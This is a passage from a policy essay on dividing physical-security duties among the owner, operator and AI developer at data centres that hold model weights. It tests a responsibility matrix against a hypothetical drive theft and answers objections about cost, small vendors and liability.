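| Cooling controls | Owner | The neocloud reports any link to its own network | A test showing no path to the servers, and a log of remote maintenance |
| Server management controllers | Neocloud | The developer checks the attestation before loading weights | Firmware record for each server, and a log of administrators' commands |
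| Network between tenants | Neocloud | Both customers report traffic they don't recognize | Switch settings, and an outside tester's attempt to cross over |
| Egress | Neocloud | The developer sets a second, separate cap | Daily totals for each customer, and two approvals for every change to the cap |
| Encryption keys | Developer | The neocloud supplies machines that can attest | A log matching every released key to an approved chip |
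| Retired drives | Neocloud | The developer checks a sample | Serial numbers matched to destruction certificates |

Responsibility for technicians' access would best go to the neocloud, which can provide escorts inside its own halls and decide when a repair can wait. The owner is also a plausible choice, since it employs or hires most of the people who repair the building. The developer could be responsible for controlling egress because it knows how much data its work should send out, but the site also needs a cap that an intruder in the developer's accounts can't lift.

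The row for retired drives covers the roughly 1,500 drives that staff will pull each year, or four a day, if the site has one drive for each chip and 1 percent of drives fail every year.

Suppose a coolant pipe leaks in one of the developer's halls at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The cooling contractor's usual technician is ill, so the contractor sends a substitute who isn't on the list. The guard checks the substitute's ID and issues a visitor badge without calling the neocloud, whose only escort on duty is in another hall. The substitute repairs the pipe, pulls a drive out of a server and leaves. The server reports a failed drive. On Monday the neocloud's staff install a new one and assume a coworker has already removed the old one.

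Twenty-six days later, the neocloud compares its serial numbers with the month's destruction certificates and finds that one drive is missing. Without a matrix, the neocloud could blame the guard and the owner could blame the absent escort. With one, the regulator can ask each company for its own evidence:

- The neocloud can't name an escort for the visit, so it has failed on technicians' access. It has also failed on the drive, although its monthly count did reveal the loss.
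- The owner's entry log shows that the guard admitted someone who wasn't on the list. The owner answers for that failure, even though the guard works for another company.
- The developer's log shows that its key server released keys only to approved chips on the site. If the drive was encrypted, the thief probably has nothing readable.

The neocloud and the owner could each face penalties for their own failures, and neither could avoid them by blaming the other. The neocloud might still recover some of its costs from the owner under the lease.

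The investigation also depends on how long the owner keeps its footage. Telehouse promises at least 30 days, Digital Realty at least 90 and DC BLOX at least 120. If the owner kept footage for 30 days, the neocloud would have four days left to ask for the recording. If the neocloud had counted its drives only every three months, the recording could have been gone. The license should therefore require the owner to keep footage for longer than the longest interval between checks at the site.

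The example also shows that the matrix has no row for telling the developer about the lost drive, so that duty falls to the neocloud as lead, without a deadline. The companies could add a row requiring notice within 24 hours. They would be more likely to spot such omissions if they rehearsed a few failures before the weights arrived.

Other omissions are harder to foresee. The units that pump coolant through the racks may send alarms to both the owner's building system and the neocloud's servers. That would create the path that the matrix's row on cooling controls is meant to rule out. If the neocloud's engineers installed the link after the last test, the owner would be accountable for a connection it didn't know about. The matrix also doesn't provide or fund the second escort. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours.

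### Objections

Landlords with many tenants can't meet a different set of terms for each one. A landlord with 200 customers, each entitled to one audit a year, would have to host almost four audits a week. This is partly why auditors write SOC reports to meet the common needs of many readers. A license could reduce the work, because one inspection by the regulator could replace many by customers, and every developer in the building would use the same terms. The problem is also smaller at the largest sites, where one neocloud often leases a whole building.

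The objection is still serious for small clusters in shared halls, like the two-megawatt ones that SF Compute places with its hosts, because their landlords have little reason to rebuild their procedures for one customer. A regulator would probably have to let these clusters meet only a basic level of security and bar developers from keeping their most valuable model weights there.

A second worry is that small companies would leave the market. The extra cost is modest for a site as large as the one above. At $30,000 each, its chips would cost $4.5 billion, and spending $5 million a year on escorts, audits and records would be about 0.1 percent of that. A local cooling contractor with a dozen employees has no such budget. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that in the card industry, a supplier without its own assessment can give its customers evidence on the specific requirements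 it handles. Similarly, the cooling contractor could supply names, background checks and work orders, and leave the full audit to the owner.

Some contractors would probably leave anyway. The Security Industry Association considers fewer vendors a security gain because they leave fewer weak points. But if three cooling companies served every frontier site in a country, a foreign intelligence service could reach many sites by recruiting someone at just one of them.

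The objection about liability is the hardest to answer. Once a matrix assigns a control to the neocloud, the owner can use it to argue that it had no duty to act, even if its guards watched the technician walk in alone. The matrix has to protect a company that has done its part on a control, or the company would gain little by doing it, but the protection should cover only that control. The card standard has a similar limit. According to WithPCI's *12.8.1 A list of all third-party service providers (TPSPs)*, using a compliant supplier doesn't remove a company's responsibility for its own compliance.

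The license could require a company that saw another's control fail, or should have seen it in its own records, to warn the accountable party and the regulator within a day. An owner whose guards watched the technician go in alone could then be penalized for not reporting it, even though the neocloud was responsible for escorting the technician. The law could also specify that the matrix determines only which company answers to the regulator, so that people harmed by a stolen model could still sue any of the three companies.
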